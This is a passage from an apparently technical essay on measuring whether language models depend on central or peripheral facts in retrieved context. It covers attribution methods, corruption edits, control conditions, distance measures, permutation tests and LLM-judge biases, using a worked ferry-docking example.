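Computation is another obstacle, because ten facts have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact values are feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, which is when leave-one-out is least reliable. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling 50 random orders and using a small trained network to estimate the value of each subset. They found leave-one-out faster and sometimes more accurate on their benchmarks, but it gave duplicated evidence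 scores near zero.

### Estimating influence from random deletions

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) reduces the computation needed to estimate influence in long texts. It splits the text into sentences, deletes each with a probability of one half, and computes how likely the model would be to give its original response from what remains. After repeating this, say, 32 times, it fits a simple formula that predicts the log-odds of the response by adding up one weight for each sentence still present. It fits the formula with LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The remaining weights are the influence scores. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

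*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out, but the two differ on the duplicate notes. When note A is present, the question is always answerable. When A is absent, it is answerable half the time, because B is still present in half of those cases. A plain linear fit to v would therefore give A a weight of 1 − ½ = ½, which matches its Shapley value. The fit is imperfect, since with both notes present it predicts ¼ + ½ + ½ = 1.25 instead of 1.

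*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster method that can beat leave-one-out at finding the evidence people have marked. The study used models that choose among fixed answers without writing text. The method uses a small linear formula, trained to predict leave-one-out scores from attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Once the model has answered, the scores take almost no extra computation. The methods were compared on 3,279 questions from seven collections. With a model called Jeff-1.1-Large, the top-ranked passage was one that annotators had marked 90.3% of the time for Jevidence, 86.4% for ContextCite and 78.4% for leave-one-out. But ContextCite did better than Jevidence on two larger Qwen models.

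To explain how Jevidence could beat the scores it learned from, Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by what happened when they deleted marked passages. On questions where deleting a single marked passage lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, Jevidence led by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large. It led by 20 to 30 points on the other questions, where the evidence was redundant, unmarked passages also contained it, or the model could answer without the document.

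Leave-one-out failed on that last group only if it was meant to measure relevance rather than influence. If a model answers from parametric knowledge, deleting the evidence has no effect, so a score of zero correctly measures the evidence's influence. Jevidence aims to find what is relevant to the question, so its high score on that group doesn't show that the model used the passage. It could therefore be used to label facts as central or peripheral, preferably with attention weights from a model other than the one under test.

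Cheng and colleagues also found that leave-one-out is sensitive to an answer proposed in the prompt. They took 550 questions about financial reports and asked the model whether a proposed answer was right. The proposal was the correct figure, a wrong figure calculated from a neighbouring number in the report, or the letter x. The passages needed to check the answer were the same each time, and Jevidence's accuracy at finding them barely changed. Leave-one-out did noticeably worse with the wrong figure or the letter, in some cases by 60% or more. A model can presumably reject "x" without reading the report, so deleting a passage has little effect on its answer. Asking "The ferry can dock, can't it?" may therefore produce different influence scores than asking neutrally.

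### Choosing memories by their effect

Influence is a more useful label when the correct answer is known, because a tester can then check whether a fact improved the model's answer. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this idea to choose which stored memories a model should see. The method scores the model's answer with no memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. It keeps the memory if the answer scores higher with it than without it, and at least as high as with the altered version.

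Srivastava tested this on 87 questions with 491 memories. On average, useful memories raised the score by 0.307, irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009, and deliberately misleading ones lowered it by 0.033. The misleading memories probably could do little harm because the model almost never succeeded without any memory. Final answers scored 0.846 when the system selected memories by effect and 0.839 when it picked the three most similar to the question. The methods differed more in which memories reached the model. Selection by similarity let through 53 of the 54 misleading memories, while selection by effect let through none.

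That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the method also used dataset labels that marked memories as harmful. The method also needs the correct answer, so it can be used for testing but not by an assistant facing a new question. Because it tries each memory alone, it would miss two memories that are useful only together. This weakness had little chance to appear in the test, which had only 89 useful memories for 87 questions.

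### What a sound labelling protocol needs

Annotators need a rule for labeling each fact before anyone runs the model, such as "If this were false, could the correct answer change?" They should also work separately and without seeing a model's suggestions. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier legal collection in which an expert reviewed a model's relevance scores and agreed with all of them. The collection's creators acknowledged that reviewing ready-made labels can introduce confirmation bias.

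At least two people should label the same facts, so that the tester can check their agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raw agreement can overstate how well annotators agree on which facts are central when most facts are peripheral. Suppose two annotators label 100 facts, each calls 10 of them central, and they agree on 90. They would agree by chance at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Both annotators called only 5 of the same facts central. The tester could drop the 10 disputed facts or have the annotators discuss them, as long as nobody has seen the outputs yet.

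Two classes are enough for a yes-or-no question about a ferry. A notice to passengers needs more, because it must include the correct docking time and could usefully include the café's opening hours, while the harbour master's middle name is irrelevant. At TREC, Upadhyay and colleagues labelled the parts of a broad question "vital" if a good answer must include them and "okay" if they are worthwhile but not essential. With a third grade for irrelevant facts, a tester can check whether the net shift rises from one grade to the next. TREC's 0-to-4 scale for passages would work less well here because it is based on how many parts of a question a passage covers. The depth of Tarnwick's harbour is enough to answer the ferry question, but it would get a 2 because it covers only one part.

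## How can the corruption itself mislead the test?

All but the smallest tests need software to corrupt the facts. The software may skip an edit, change more than the tester asked for, or write a sentence so odd that the model reacts to the oddness. If these errors are more common for central facts than for peripheral ones, they can create a difference between the two groups or hide a real one.

### Edits that never happened

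In a small fact-checking experiment in September 2026, a researcher gave questions, each with three retrieved passages, to a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. Software corrupted up to three of the passages for each question by swapping a name or number, or by inserting a negation. The model produced 1,911 answers.

A rounding error left the first version of the experiment without an uncorrupted condition, so it could not show what the corruption had changed. If the Tarnwick test had the same mistake, the "original" memo might already give a depth of 2 metres. Answers to the two memos would then hardly differ, and the model would seem to ignore the depth.

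The software also made fewer edits than the researcher requested, because passages with nothing to swap stayed the same. The number swaps altered all three passages in only 6% of the cases where they should have. The researcher therefore rescored the answers by how many passages had actually changed. The "fooled rate", roughly the share of previously correct answers that the model no longer got right, was 0.4% with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

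Skipped edits weaken the measured effect in proportion to how often they occur. If an edit goes through with probability p, and a skipped edit leaves the outputs as they were, then:

measured net shift = p × true net shift

Suppose a model's true net shifts are 0.20 for central facts and 0.10 for peripheral ones, but the software makes only 40% of the intended central edits and 90% of the peripheral ones. The measured shifts are then 0.08 and 0.09, so the test gives a difference of −0.01 instead of 0.10. This could easily happen if the depth appears in a memo as "six metres" and the café's opening year as "1998", and the software recognises only digits.

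Dropping the failed edits removes this error but changes which facts the test covers. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to replace the answer to each of 174,640 questions and succeeded for 56.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the failures occurred because the software didn't recognise the answer as a name, date or number. Often the answer was a descriptive phrase, a common noun, or a yes or no. In a lease, the central fact may be a condition, such as that the tenant needs written consent to keep a dog, while the peripheral facts are names and dates. A tester who drops the failed edits would then have plenty of peripheral facts but few central ones, and those few would be unusual.

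### Wrong answers without adoption

The model adopted the falsehood at a rate of 15.2% for swapped names and numbers and 1.1% for negations, so the fooled rate of 72.0% should not be read as how often it repeated a falsehood. Adoption also fell when all three passages were corrupt, while abstention kept rising. The negation figure is a lower bound, because the scoring looked for an explicit negative word and could miss an answer that reversed the claim in other words.

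The instructions help explain the abstentions. The model was to answer only from the supplied passages and to say "Not enough information" if they weren't sufficient. When the researcher supplied irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, so its accuracy was 0%. With no passages at all it was right 83.7% of the time, so it knew many of the answers. The fooled rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the model trusts a false passage more than its own knowledge, since the instructions ruled out using that knowledge.

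Accuracy with clean passages was 77.6%, about 6 points lower than with no passages. This gap does not by itself show that retrieval made the model worse. As the researcher pointed out, the runs without passages used a different instruction, so the gap combines the effects of the passages and the instruction.

The researcher also withdrew two earlier claims. The first was that some types of corruption overturn more correct answers than others, with name swaps overturning the most. The experiment could not distinguish the three types by fooled rate. Its 1,911 answers came from only 37 distinct questions, and repeating a question adds little information about how the model would handle a new one. The second was advice to retrieve more passages from more varied sources, which the experiment could not support because every run with passages used exactly three.

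### Copies that the edit misses

Long documents repeat their facts in several forms. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) lists examples such as a summary at the front, a sentence that restates a chart, and the same figure in several financial statements. If the edit misses a copy, that copy can keep the answer the same, as with the news about Sandy's father, or change it for the wrong reason.

If the Tarnwick memo gives the depth as 6 metres in its first paragraph and again in a tide table, changing only the first figure makes the memo contradict itself. A model might reasonably point out the contradiction and decline to give a verdict. Its output would differ greatly from its output for the original memo, but the tester would have measured the response to an inconsistent source instead of a false one. This problem is probably more common with central facts, because writers tend to repeat them.

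Editing all the copies together avoids this, but it can be hard to do well. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes edits to medical cases that also update repetitions of the fact and any statement that directly conflicts with the new version, which requires some understanding of the text. Ju and colleagues used a simpler rule that replaced every occurrence of a name. When they changed the actor David Soul's birthplace from Chicago to Amritsar, the edited passage placed Amritsar in Illinois and gave it a baseball team called the White Sox.

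Automatic checks don't catch leftover details that conflict with the new name. Ju and colleagues checked 200 edited passages to see whether the new name was there, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable. All 200 passed, but an edit that produced "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass too. The sample also came from only one of their two sources. In an example from the other source, the edit was meant to replace the Maldives with Sri Lanka, but the printed excerpt still describes the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives.

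*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which a language model accepts an edit only if the edit replaces a single value, keeps the surrounding wording and stays within a length limit. Changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds information without contradicting anything. A tester could apply the same rule to each copy of a fact.

### Deleting, denying and replacing

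The type of edit also determines what the best answer is. Here are five versions of the Tarnwick memo, with the question still being whether a ferry that needs 4 metres can dock:

| What the memo says about the depth | Best answer |
|---|---|
| It is 6 metres | Yes |
| Nothing | The memo doesn't say |
| It is not 6 metres | The memo doesn't settle it |
| It is 2 metres | No |
| It is 2 metres in one place and 6 in another | The memo contradicts itself |

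Negation is the easiest corruption to misjudge. "The harbour is not 6 metres deep" contradicts the original, but the harbour could still be 5 or 9 metres deep. A tester who expects the model to answer "no" would mark it as failing if it carefully declined to answer. Negating a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the harbour is open in winter, doesn't have this problem.

A tester therefore shouldn't average the results of different types of edit, and especially shouldn't use one type mainly for central facts and another mainly for peripheral ones. If the software deletes the depth but replaces the café's opening year, any difference in the results could come from the facts' importance or from one being missing and the other false.

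### How false should the new value be?

A replacement can be slightly wrong or absurd, and models treat the two differently. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the answers in supplied passages by graded amounts, called offsets. One passage reports a 2006 census of an Iranian village. Changing the year to 1966 is an offset of 40, and changing it to 2106 is an offset of 100.

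The models had to give the true answer despite the false passage. Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often each model would be right if it ignored every false passage and relied on its own knowledge. The results for two of the five models, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Offset | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the false passage | 23.3 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 57.0 | 61.7 |
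| GPT-4o, from its own knowledge | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the false passage | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from its own knowledge | 31.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 41.7 |

GPT-4o rejected large errors much more often than small ones. At the two largest error sizes, it did better with the false passage than from its own knowledge, presumably because the rest of the passage was still useful. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always failed, whatever the size of the error.

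The rows for the models' own knowledge involve no passage, so they should be flat if the questions were the same at every offset. They aren't, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores range from 21.7% to 41.7%, so the questions were apparently easier at some offsets than at others. That could account for part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's small rise. It can't account for GPT-4o's rise, because GPT-4o answered about half the questions correctly without a passage at every offset. Editing the same fact at every offset would still be better.

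The model's prior knowledge also changed how it responded to large errors. Zhou and colleagues asked each question 32 times without a passage to see how reliably the model recalled the answer. When it nearly always recalled the answer, it soon stopped following the passage as the error grew. When it seldom or never recalled the answer, it followed the passage more than 70% of the time even at the largest offsets.

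A test with central and peripheral facts can go wrong in the same way. If the software changes the depth of a well-known harbour from 6 metres to 600 and the café's opening year from 1998 to 2004, the model may reject the depth as a misprint and accept the year. The model would then look insensitive to the central fact, even though it had read the depth and rejected it for good reason.

A tester can grade the edits to see whether the result depends on their size, or keep the size constant and vary only the consequence. Changing Tarnwick's depth from 6 metres to 3 should reverse the verdict, while changing it from 6 metres to 9 should not. Both edits replace one digit and shift the depth by 3 metres. If the verdict changes equally often after each, the model is reacting to the edit rather than to what the new depth implies.

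Yang and colleagues ran a check of this sort with medical questions. They made a patient one year older and asked whether the patient was male, which age doesn't affect. For the smaller of their two models, four of their five measures showed no more change than a paraphrase caused, and the fifth was just below the usual threshold for significance.

### Checking the edits by hand

Somebody also has to read the edited text. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, used GPT-4o to write false evidence about claims from fact-checking websites and other collections. Some of it replaced names and other details ("entity" edits), and some rewrote the evidence to contradict the original more broadly ("semantic" edits). Three people then judged 100 examples, and the majority decided whether each one passed:

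| Question for the annotators | Entity edits | Semantic edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still about the same claim? | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Does it contain the intended contradiction? | 94% | 88% | 91% |
| Does it point to the intended wrong verdict? | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| Is it fluent and free of obvious signs of editing? | 94% | 90% | 92% |

The annotators agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa (which allows more than two annotators) of 0.76. An example counted as valid if it passed the first three questions. Sun and colleagues don't give that combined rate, but their table implies that it was between 74%, if different examples failed each question, and 88%, if the same ones did.

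The third question matters most for a corruption test. One false claim in the collection is that Mitt Romney's health-care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The invented evidence was supposed to make the claim look true, but the printed excerpt mentions only rising premiums, limited access to care and disappointed residents. A model that still rejects the claim after reading this is correct, but it would be scored as having resisted misleading evidence. In the Tarnwick test, such an edit would count against the model, because its answer would stay the same after a supposedly central change. If 12% of the central edits don't support a new answer, even a perfect model will keep its old answer in 12% of cases.

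An edit can pass all four questions and still be large. One of Sun and colleagues' examples starts from a report of American strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen in March 2025, during Donald Trump's second term. The edited version moves the strikes to Oman in 2026, renames the operation, and places it in Joe Biden's second term. A model might reject the report only because Biden never had a second term, and the tester couldn't tell which change was responsible.

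Annotators should judge the edits to central and peripheral facts without knowing which is which. They should also rate how plausible each new statement is, so that the tester can compare the two groups. The size of the change in metres or years can't replace these ratings, because 20 years is a small error in the age of a castle and a large one in the age of a café.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

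Each comparison below removes a different explanation for a change in the output:

| Condition | Tarnwick example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | The original memo, several times | Baseline variation |
| Paraphrase | The same facts in new words | The effect of rewording |
| Irrelevant text | A memo about library opening hours | The effect of having text that doesn't help |
| No context | The question alone | What the model can answer from training or by guessing |
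| Matched edits | Similar changes to central and peripheral facts | The effect of a fact's relevance |

The same software should produce both the paraphrase and the corruption, because it may introduce changes unrelated to the corruption. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with pictures by also running the image editor with an instruction to preserve the content, which exposes any accidental changes. To keep the paraphrase about as large as the edit, Yang and colleagues aimed to match the share of changed words and word fragments to within half a percentage point, and allowed the software 50 attempts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, used a stricter comparison to test a measure of text quality. They compared each harmful edit with the most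 heavily reworded harmless version of the same passages, so that they wouldn't mistake heavy rewriting for damage.

A single corrupted or irrelevant memo may have peculiarities that affect the result. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) uses two documents of each of seven kinds for every question, including documents with a false answer and documents with an irrelevant fact. If two documents of the same kind produce different results, the difference probably comes from the particular documents rather than their kind.

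The instructions should stay the same in every condition, but "answer only from the memo" makes no sense when there is no memo. A tester could use a neutral instruction throughout, such as "Answer the question, using any text supplied", and test the stricter instruction separately.

Matching the central and peripheral edits is harder than adding conditions. A harbour's depth and a café's opening year are different types of fact, so the depth is better paired with another length. If the memo gives both the harbour's depth and the terminal's ceiling height as 6 metres, the tester can change either "6" to "3". The edits are then equally long and about equally plausible, but only the change in depth affects the ferry.

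An even closer match comes from changing the question. Asking when the café opened swaps the roles of the depth and the opening year, so a tester can make both edits under both questions and calculate:

½ × [(depth, ferry) − (year, ferry) + (year, café) − (depth, café)]

Each pair of words stands for the net shift after editing that fact under that question. Suppose the replacement year looks odd and adds 0.05 to the shift under both questions. The 0.05 is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. It would not cancel if the odd year disturbed answers about the café more than answers about the ferry, so the tester should still report all four shifts.

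## How reliably can a change in meaning be measured?

Well-matched edits are of little use unless the tester can measure how they changed the answers. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges score the same outputs. The measured damage from false input was more than three times as large with one judge as with the other. Embedding distance, which the Tarnwick calculation used, can be smaller for a reversed verdict than for a rewording.

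### Five ways to compare answers

The simplest test is whether two answers match exactly, which works if the model can answer only "yes" or "no". With free text, the tester first has to extract the verdict. A keyword search can miss reversals that are worded unexpectedly, and the scoring of negations in the September 2026 fact-checking experiment could miss them for the same reason.

Answer probabilities can reveal effects too small to change many answers, as they did with the biographies of professors and nurses. In longer answers, though, a probability applies only to one particular wording. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation but can have different probabilities.

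Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, examined questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a relevant document. Accuracy would show no effect of the document on these questions, so they compared probabilities. The document significantly raised the average log-probability of the words in the answer for 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that the document made the models more confident, although some of the rise may have come from copying its wording, because the next word is more predictable within a copied phrase.

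Embedding distance doesn't require the model's probabilities, but embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as what a sentence claims. Here are three possible answers about the ferry:

- A: "The ferry can dock at low tide."
- B: "The ferry cannot dock at low tide."
- C: "The boat will have enough water to moor when the sea is lowest."

A and C are equivalent, while B says the opposite. But A and B share nearly all their words, so the distances might look like this (the numbers are invented):

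| Pair | Same verdict? | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | 0.05 |
| A and C | Yes | 0.30 |
| B and C | No | 0.31 |

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which measures built on language models underestimated how much a negation changes a sentence's meaning.

An entailment model would handle this example better. It classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The tester can compare every output with the statement "The ferry can dock at low tide". A and C imply it, and B contradicts it. The model also needs the question as input, because "Yes" implies nothing by itself. Requiring two outputs to imply each other would be a mistake. "Yes, with 2 metres to spare" implies that the ferry can dock, but the reverse isn't true, even though the verdict is the same. The method is harder to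 apply to a long notice to passengers, which has no single statement to check.

An LLM judge is the most flexible option, since the tester can tell it in plain words to score by the verdict and ignore the phrasing. The tester then has to check whether its scores follow those instructions.

### Variation in both conditions

The net shift subtracts the variation among the original outputs but ignores the variation among the corrupted ones. Energy distance corrects for both:

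2E[d(Y, Y′)] − E[d(Y₁, Y₂)] − E[d(Y′₁, Y′₂)]

Y is an output from the original memo, and Y′ is an output from the corrupted one. Y₁ and Y₂ are two separate outputs from the original memo, and Y′₁ and Y′₂ are two separate outputs from the corrupted memo. E is the average, and d is whichever distance the tester chooses.

The energy distance detects a change that the net shift does not when half of the original answers are yes and half are no, but all of them are no after the edit. If d is 0 when two verdicts agree and 1 when they differ, its average is 0.5 between original and edited answers, 0.5 among original answers, and 0 among edited answers. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

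Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use energy distance to find which words in a prompt affect a model's answers. They replace a word with similar ones, collect outputs from each version and compare the outputs' embeddings. They wanted a measure that captures "different moments of the distribution", which include its spread as well as its average. Energy distance can do this only for some choices of the distance d.

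The usual choice for embeddings is d = 1 − cosine similarity. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings is just their dot product. Let μ be the mean of the original embeddings and μ′ the mean of the corrupted ones. Because the outputs are independent, the average of a dot product is the dot product of the averages:

E[d(Y, Y′)] = 1 − μ · μ′

E[d(Y₁, Y₂)] = 1 − |μ|²

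E[d(Y′₁, Y′₂)] = 1 − |μ′|²

Putting these into the formula gives:

2(1 − μ · μ′) − (1 − |μ|²) − (1 − |μ′|²) = |μ|² − 2μ · μ′ + |μ′|² = |μ − μ′|²

So the energy distance is now only the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. It is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the outputs are different. Suppose the embeddings of the original memo's outputs are split evenly between (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and those of the corrupted memo's outputs between (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). The two memos never produce the same output, but both means are (0.8, 0, 0), so the energy distance is 0.

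A wider spread around the same direction shortens the mean but adds little to the energy distance. If the mean's length falls from 0.98 to 0.92, the average distance between two outputs from the same memo rises almost fourfold, from about 0.04 to 0.15, yet the energy distance is only 0.06² = 0.0036.

A tester can avoid this by using the straight-line distance between embeddings as d. Energy distance is then zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with equal means, it is about 0.50. The other study by Rauba and colleagues, which introduced their permutation test, used a different measure that also responds to spread. It compares the whole distribution of similarities among original outputs with the distribution of similarities between original and edited outputs.

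None of these formulas can correct for flaws in the embeddings. Suppose the original memo produces answers A and C equally often, so the average distance between two original outputs is 0.15. After an edit to the depth, every answer is B, which reverses the verdict. With the distances in the table, the energy distance is 2 × 0.18 − 0.15 − 0 = 0.21. If an edit to the café's opening year instead makes the model always use the wording in A, the verdict stays the same, but the energy distance is 2 × 0.15 − 0.15 − 0 = 0.15. Reversing every verdict therefore scores only slightly higher than always using the same wording. For a question with a clear verdict, it is better to classify the verdicts first and apply the formula to those.

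### Is the difference more than chance?

Energy distance is easy to overestimate in small samples. The formula that Rauba and colleagues give for it averages over all pairs of outputs from the same memo, including each output paired with itself. With ten outputs, ten of the hundred pairs match an output with itself and have a distance of zero. Both within-memo averages are therefore a tenth too low, so the result tends to be above zero even if the edit did nothing.

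A permutation test allows for this, because each random split of the pooled outputs has the same error. The tester must shuffle the outputs and recalculate the distances each time. Shuffling the distances would be wrong because they aren't independent, as one odd output affects every pair it belongs to. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of random splits)

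With 999 random splits, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A large p-value means only that the chosen measure detected no change in meaning. Rauba and colleagues warn that the distributions of outputs may still differ in ways the measure doesn't register.

Shuffling the ten outputs for the ferry question can show only that an edit affected the answers to that question, however many outputs the tester collects. To find out whether the model treats central and peripheral facts differently in general, the tester has to compare results across questions. Each question gives one number, its average net shift for central facts minus its average for peripheral facts. If the two kinds of edit had the same effect, the labels "central" and "peripheral" would be interchangeable within each question, and swapping them would only reverse the number's sign. The tester therefore reverses the signs for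 a random selection of questions, recalculates the mean across all questions, and repeats this many times to see how often the recalculated mean is at least as large as the real one.

Eight questions give 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs. If all eight numbers are positive, only the observed pattern gives a mean as large as the observed mean, so p = 1/256, or about 0.004. With four questions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, which misses the usual 5% threshold no matter how many outputs the tester has for each question.

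The tester can find a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement and recalculating the result. Kochelka and colleagues did this 10,000 times, keeping sentences from the same source data together.

### What changes an LLM judge's score?

Aksoy and colleagues tested how LLM judges rate the similarity of two documents that differ in one sentence. They took a sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article and altered it in one of three ways: inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. They added up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after, from the same article or an unrelated one. A judge then compared this text with the unaltered version and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. They tested seven judges, for a total of 4,200 combinations of judge, alteration and surrounding text,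 each covering at least 100 documents.

All seven judges gave the lowest average scores to negations and the highest to swaps of "and" and "or", with replaced names in between. With the original surrounding text, negations scored 37 points lower than and/or swaps with GPT-4o, but only 5 or 6 points lower with the three GPT-5.6 models. When the document was a single sentence, its negation scored 18 on average with GPT-4o and 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every negation inserted the word "not", so the judges may have reacted to that word rather than to the change in meaning.

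This ranking could produce a false result in the Tarnwick test. Editing the depth typically changes "can" to "cannot" in the output, whereas editing the café's opening year replaces one date with another. Even if both edits changed the output equally often, a judge that takes off more points for a negation would report a larger shift for the depth, the central fact.

GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, respectively, when the altered sentence was in the first half of the document. For the other judges, the difference was about one point at most. If a model gives its verdict first and mentions the café at the end, scoring it with either GPT-4o or Gemma 4 would make it seem slightly more sensitive to the depth than it is.

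Scores rose with document length, as expected when only one sentence has changed. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. A tester who counted any score below 90 as a change in meaning would therefore find a change in about 1% of these pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 84% with GPT-4o.

Unrelated surrounding text raised the scores in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and edit type, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences can contradict the altered one, which makes the change look worse. For example, a sentence saying that O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway conflicts with an article that describes O'Hare as a major hub, but not with an article about the film *Goodfellas*.

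The scores also depended on the instructions. The main prompt described what scores of 0–25, 26–50 and so on should mean. Removing these descriptions raised Gemma's average score for negations from 81 to 91 and reduced its position effect from 6.0 points to 0.9. Another prompt, meant to make the score more objective, had Gemma list the facts in each document so that a program could count exact matches. A document compared with itself then scored only 58 on average, because Gemma listed the facts differently each time. Any tester can easily check a judge by having it compare texts with themselves.

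Judges also vary from one run to the next. When Aksoy and colleagues had single-sentence pairs scored twice, 19% to 70% of the pairs got the same score both times, depending on the judge. The two scores differed by an average of 2.5 to 10.8 points.

### The same outputs under two judges

Random variation in a judge's scores tends to average out over many outputs, but a bias towards one condition doesn't. Kochelka and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied whether models describe false data less faithfully than true data.

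The researchers turned questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real people, places or dates, and fictional versions by using invented names. This produced 2,847 sets of one to nine statements: 1,023 factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, put each set into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The models were instructed to use only the information given, and they produced 102,492 outputs in total.

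An LLM judge rated how faithful each output was to its data, from 1 to 5. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the matched factual sets averaged 4.49, the fictional ones 4.46 and the counterfactual ones 4.44. Before rounding, the counterfactual sets scored 0.049 points lower than the factual ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the difference was 0.177 points.

| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview |
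|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual penalty | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| Weighted κ with people, 540 outputs used for tuning | 0.712 | 0.555 |
| Weighted κ with people, 108 new outputs | 0.711 | 0.350 |
| Same score as people, 108 new outputs | 71.3% | 48.1% |

Weighted Cohen's κ counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. Kochelka and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by running DeepSeek on the 540 outputs, which may explain why DeepSeek's agreement with people fell so much on new outputs. Claude Opus 5 agreed with people most closely, at 0.776 and 0.755, but was too expensive to use on the full set.

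The two judges also disagreed about what was wrong with the outputs. For the largest models, DeepSeek reported invented information in 3.2% of outputs when the model had classified its data as factual, and in 10.7% when it had classified the data as counterfactual. Kimi reported 0.6% and 0.7%. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek could plausibly have concluded that models add their own knowledge when they classify data as counterfactual. DeepSeek's scores on the first 540 outputs would have given the researcher little reason to distrust it, since 80.9% were within one point of the human scores.

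Even Kimi's smaller penalty is hard to interpret. On the 648 outputs that people also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 for factual data, 0.25 for fictional data and 0.16 for counterfactual data. Relative to people's scores, Kimi's therefore favoured factual over counterfactual data by 0.19 points, nearly four times the penalty itself. Subtracting this bias would turn the penalty into an advantage for counterfactual data. But the rated sample deliberately included a larger share of low-scoring outputs than the full set, so the same correction may not apply to the full set.

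The confidence interval for Kimi's penalty excluded zero, but this only rules out luck in the choice of source data as the explanation. Resampling can't remove a bias that affects every sample in the same way.

Telling DeepSeek whether each set was factual, fictional or counterfactual raised its scores by 0.148 on average and lowered its agreement with people. The same change moved Kimi's scores by 0.050, which is within the variation between repeated runs. It is therefore safer not to tell a judge the type of edit.

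Kochelka and colleagues conclude that conflicting knowledge has a small effect in this setting, and that they can't cleanly separate it from the judge's bias and the difficulty of writing about odd data. This doesn't show that models readily accept claims they know to be false, because a model that doesn't recognise a false statement has no conflict to resolve. The researchers chose obscure local facts, and the best model correctly sorted the sets into factual, fictional and counterfactual only 54.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The largest models also scored 4.94 for factual data, which left little room to detect differences near the top of the scale.

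Some individual outputs did show a conflict between the supplied facts and what the model already knew. Llama 4 Scout received a set of facts that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but wrote the true year, 1620. When given 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, it objected that Kryl hadn't been born yet. Such cases were too rare to move the average much. Adding an instruction to treat every statement as authoritative didn't reduce the penalty.

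There are other reasons for caution. None of the people who rated the outputs spoke Upper Sorbian, and each output had only one final human rating. The models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low. Their task was to restate facts, so the results may not carry over to questions where they have to draw a conclusion, such as whether a ferry can dock.

The corruption test needs separate checks of how often the judge agrees with people on central and on peripheral edits, because one overall figure can hide errors that affect one kind more than the other. The sample also has to be large enough to reveal a modest difference between conditions. Yeh and Li compared 50 of their judge's verdicts (correct, incorrect or abstained) with a person's and found one disagreement. That is reassuring for short factual answers, but 50 checks are too few to reveal such a difference.

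### Asking the model where its answer came from

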